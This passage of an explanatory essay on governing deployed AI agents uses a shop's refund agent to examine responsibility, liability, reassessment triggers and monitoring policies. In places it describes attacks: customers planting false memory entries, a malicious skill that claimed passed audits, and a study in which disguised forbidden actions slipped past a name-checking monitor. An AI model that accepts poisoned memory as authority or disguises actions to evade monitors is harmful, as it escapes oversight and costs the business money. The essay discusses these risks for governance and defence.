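| Harness maker | The loop, default prompts and permission checks | It doesn't know what each deployer intends |
| Registry operator | Which tools and skills people can find there | It doesn't control installed copies |
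| Deployer | Credentials, limits, instructions and the choice of every other part | It knows little about the model's training and known failures |
| User | Requests and, through them, memory entries | Users see only their own conversations |
| The agent | Its memory, and sometimes its skills, settings or harness code | It has no money or legal standing |

The authors of tools and skills have similar power, because they can edit their work after a registry has listed it.

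### Why one responsible party isn't enough

A rule that applies only to frontier developers covers the first row, and the second when the same company makes the harness. But all four changes in the refund example (to a memory entry, a tool description, a skill and a permission) could happen without the developer doing anything. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that California and New York base their heavier duties on the kind of company that developed a model. This approach avoids classifying each system by risk, but it may miss capable agents that smaller companies build or deploy.

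Making the developer answer for every change would give it duties it can't carry out. If 20,000 businesses each ran an agent that saved 400 memory entries a day, the developer would have to check eight million entries daily, and it would need to know each business's policies to recognize a false entry. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting.

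Vendors' contracts often shift responsibility to users. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a review of 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The vendors consistently gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. That is reasonable when a programmer checks each suggestion, but harder to defend when a vendor's overnight update changes what an agent does on its own.

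Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose a middle course for regulated businesses such as banks. The business would remain primarily responsible. Developers and other suppliers would answer according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft, a supplier with an interest in where these duties fall, funded the research. The proposal still fits the table better than either extreme, but it could leave each party blaming the next. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility under current designs is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable".

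### Ways to extend the rules

**Regulators could certify the deployed system.** *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk systems that remain valid only while the system stays within its approved scope. A regulator could suspend a certificate after a serious incident or an unapproved change. This would put the refund limit and the tool list under the same approval as the model. Under the EU's amended AI Act, a business that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose already becomes its provider, and the original provider must generally help it comply. That rule doesn't address a poisoned memory, which changes an agent's conduct but not its purpose.

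The approach also needs many inspectors. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, while the experts who led drafting of the EU code wanted 200 people working on the act. Even 200 people could not approve every business's configuration.

**Registries and harness makers should have duties.** Gardhouse and colleagues point out that outside toolmakers count as neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to govern them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the software wrapped around the model is ultimately responsible for protecting users from harm, though users remain responsible for choosing to rely on the whole chain.

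The duties could be modest. A registry could verify publishers, keep old versions and, when it removes a skill, warn everyone who installed it. A harness maker could announce changes to default prompts and permission checks before they take effect. But volunteers write many tools and may stop publishing if the duties become heavy. The people running a registry also can't know whether "refund the whole order" is correct policy at a particular shop.

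**Require developers to test representative configurations.** Signatories to the EU code have already agreed to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues support acting at the model level where it is more reliable, such as to stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data, because otherwise every business would have to build the same safeguard. Choosing representative configurations is difficult because five harnesses, 20 sets of tools and ten sets of skills make 1,000 combinations, even without a memory store. Such tests can show that a model is easy to manipulate, but they can't establish that the shop's own agent is safe.

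One option is to rely on liability and existing law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI system as a product and its provider as the manufacturer, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). More businesses may therefore have to pay for harm. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways to divide responsibility, by each party's role and by what caused the harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) develops the causal approach by giving each party a score from 0 to 1 for each harmful event.

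Suppose a false memory entry costs the shop $240. The customer who planted it, the maker of the software that dropped the entry's source label, and the shop that let it influence a payment might all share the blame. Nobody can divide that blame if the log doesn't show where the entry came from. Reed and colleagues write that legal responsibility usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, which is often difficult with autonomous AI. A lawsuit against an anonymous skill author will probably recover nothing. Data-protection and computer-crime laws already cover some tampering, but like lawsuits, they mostly apply after the harm has occurred.

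**Duties should scale with the agent's authority.** Few obligations would apply to an agent that suggests recipes and many to one that moves money, whoever made their parts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines an agent's authority by the data it has the right to access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted granular permissions that organizations can audit.

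An agent's permissions are the best starting point for most businesses because a deployer can list them even when it can't judge the model. But permissions are an imperfect guide to harm. A news recommender with no authority to spend money can still mislead a million readers, so the number of people affected must also count.

### How an approval goes out of date

If the shop reassessed its agent after every memory write, at 400 writes a day and ten minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours a day. If it never reassessed, the agent would soon differ from the one it originally approved.

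*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this a problem of "evidence currency". Military testers normally assume that a test result holds until somebody declares a change to the system. The study gives the example of an agent that maintains a picture of events at sea while officers change shifts. It passes on its inferences and the original observations without marking which is which. Its behavior may then change although its software hasn't, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would preserve the approved configuration but defeat the purpose of giving it a memory. The study draws on 26 documents and a dozen interviews and tested no agents, but the same problem would arise in any agent with a lasting memory.

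Legal terms don't define how much change is too much. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that rules use phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely tie them to a measurable difference in behavior. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but this mainly concerns retraining, and replacing every tool an agent has would use no training compute.

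### The governance-load score

Tallam offers a formula for comparing how hard different layers are to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly a change affects later behavior, *r* is how easily people can reverse it, and *o* is how easily they can observe it. Each runs from 0 to 1. The small constant ε keeps the result finite when a layer is almost invisible. For memory, Tallam uses μ = 0.70, c = 0.80, r = 0.35, o = 0.55 and ε = 0.05:

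g = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61

An agent's written self-description scores only 0.02, because people can easily read and restore it, while weights that an agent retrains itself score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the idea and says the score is not a calibrated benchmark.

The formula is still useful for seeing what would help. If source records made memory easier to repair and raised *r* from 0.35 to 0.80, the score would fall from 0.61 to 0.19 without anyone limiting what the agent could save.

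The score is less useful for deciding whether one particular change needs review. Suppose a layer rarely changes, so that μ is 0.01. Even if a change there had the greatest possible effect and nobody could reverse it, the score would stay below 0.01 as long as the layer was fully visible. The shop's refund limit could be such a layer, and one bad edit to it could cost thousands of dollars. The score also treats layers separately, although in Tallam's experiment an edit to the self-description shaped memories that outlasted the edit. Tallam advises reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer requires, which for most agents means at the pace their memory changes.

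### Three changes and three triggers

Kaptein and colleagues would register each agent with a hash of its definition and require a new registration whenever someone revised a prompt or added a tool. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) would let an agent learn freely but require the operator's signature for anything that widened its authority. As the military study suggests, a deployer could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give both versions the same sample of requests, and investigate when their behavior diverges.

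The table applies these triggers to three changes at the shop. The rewritten rule replaces "a supervisor approves refunds over $300" with "a supervisor approves refunds over $300 if the photograph is unclear".

| Change | New definition? | Wider authority? | Different behavior from the frozen copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves that a customer prefers store credit | No | No | Slightly, for that customer |
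| The shop adds a tool that pays by bank transfer | Yes | Yes | Only if a request leads the agent to use the tool |
| A manager rewrites the approval rule | Yes, if the definition includes the rule | Yes | Only if the sample includes large refunds with clear photographs |

**The stored preference** needs to be logged but not reassessed. However, an entry saying "never ask a supervisor about this customer's refunds" would also look like a preference. In a similar robot example from Qin and colleagues, a note that a glass shelf flexes is harmless, while a remembered rule to override grip limits when uncertain would give the robot new authority. Reviewers therefore have to judge an entry by what it would permit, wherever the agent stores it.

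Software can make part of that judgment. Qin and colleagues tried to get 32 disguised forbidden actions past several monitors. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through. The researchers built both the test and the monitors, and they acknowledge that nobody has a reliable tracer for agents that can do anything. Tracing is much easier for a refund agent with a few well-defined tools.

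The new payment tool should trigger a reassessment before the agent uses it, and the test should include the agent's actual memory. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with stored experience stop checking whether a tool still works the same way. When a tool changed, they repeated the old usage 69% of the time if the tool's definition showed the change, and 99% if only its documentation did. Labeling memories with the tool's version helped little. If the shop's old tool took amounts in cents and the new one takes dollars, an agent that keeps entering cents could turn a $180 refund into $18,000. Testing a fresh copy with no memories might not reveal this error.

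The rewritten rule also widens the agent's authority, although it adds no tool. The shop can estimate part of the effect by counting the large refunds with clear photographs in last month's log. *agent-risk* (2026) examines when such logs are enough. In its tests on two proposed controls, the log alone settled neither decision, but rerunning only the unresolved cases led to the same decisions as a live test and took half as many agent calls. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate the new rule, so it suits a rule that the harness enforces without telling the agent. If the rule is in the prompt, the agent may propose different refunds after reading it, and the shop needs new runs.

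*Silent Updates* proposes a different response for each type of change, rather than a single decision about whether to reassess. New capabilities trigger a new evaluation, drift in behavior triggers updated documentation, and changed components trigger disclosure. The payment tool would probably require both disclosure and evaluation.

Agents also need to be reassessed when there has been no known change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a deployed agent's performance changed at times when its records showed no new release. A change of reviewers had also hidden real improvement in the agent's work, so tests run months apart need comparable graders. Behavioral tests can also miss a change of model. In a test by Qin and colleagues, two leading models from different companies gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so that test could not have detected a swap between them.

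A workable rule for a shop like this one would require approval before any increase in the agent's authority, targeted tests after other changes to prompts, tools or skills, and regular tests of the live agent with its memory intact. Qin and colleagues warn that approvals become a formality if people have to give them too often. They suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits the operator has already approved. For example, the shop's owner might agree in November that managers can raise the refund limit to as much as $400 during the holidays.

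### Policies that follow the path

Kaptein and colleagues offer a way to rely less on reassessment by judging each action in light of what the agent has already done. Before each step, software outside the agent receives the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and a shared record of what other agents have done. Each policy then returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate that policy.

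Under one possible policy, if the agent has read a file with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5, any message it tries to send outside the company scores 0.6. The same message scores zero if the agent has read nothing sensitive. Another policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval. Ordinary access control can't express either rule.

The system combines the scores *q* from *n* policies into the probability of at least one violation:

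v = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Five policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.41, so an organization can block an action that no single policy would block. The calculation treats the policies as independent, so if all five are triggered by the same risk, it counts that risk five times.

These policies apply whatever caused the action. The shop could stop a false memory entry from releasing a large refund without approval, and wouldn't have to assess 400 entries a day to do it. But the policies catch only what somebody thought to write down, and slow drift can stay below every threshold. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, which is developing a product of this kind. The product's scores still indicate severity, because nobody has enough records of real violations to turn them into reliable probabilities.

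### Privacy, cost and concentrated power

Keeping the records that make this possible can also do harm. A log detailed enough for investigators to explain a refund contains the customer's messages and perhaps an address or a medical excuse, and a frozen copy is useful only if the shop keeps real requests to replay. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the policy decisions widely available for audit while restricting the content to people investigating an incident. When a customer asks the shop to delete personal data, the log can record the deletion without keeping the data. Investigators would then sometimes be unable to explain an old payment, which is reasonable for ordinary refunds but harder to accept for hospital treatment.

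Reed and colleagues observe that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. If an outside reviewer charged $2,000 for a reassessment and the shop needed one every month, the fee would equal about 7% of the $27,000 it refunds. A chain of 500 shops with one shared configuration would pay $4 per shop. If duties scaled with the agent's authority, the shop could qualify for a cheaper review by capping its total daily refunds. Without that option, many small businesses will buy a preapproved agent from a large vendor.

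Approved registries could concentrate power further. If deployers could meet their legal duties by installing only approved tools, whoever ran the registry would decide which tools most businesses could use. A company that also sold models or harnesses could delay a rival's tool and claim it was being cautious. Mistakes would also spread widely. One malicious skill described earlier was listed as having passed three security audits, and legal approval would have encouraged even more people to trust it.

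Legislators could reduce this danger by allowing several registries, requiring each to publish its reasons for rejecting a tool, and letting deployers install unlisted tools after their own review. Each of these measures also gives attackers another way in. That risk is probably worth taking for an agent that can spend only a few hundred dollars a day, but a short approved list is easier to justify for one that can authorize transfers at an exchange like Binance.
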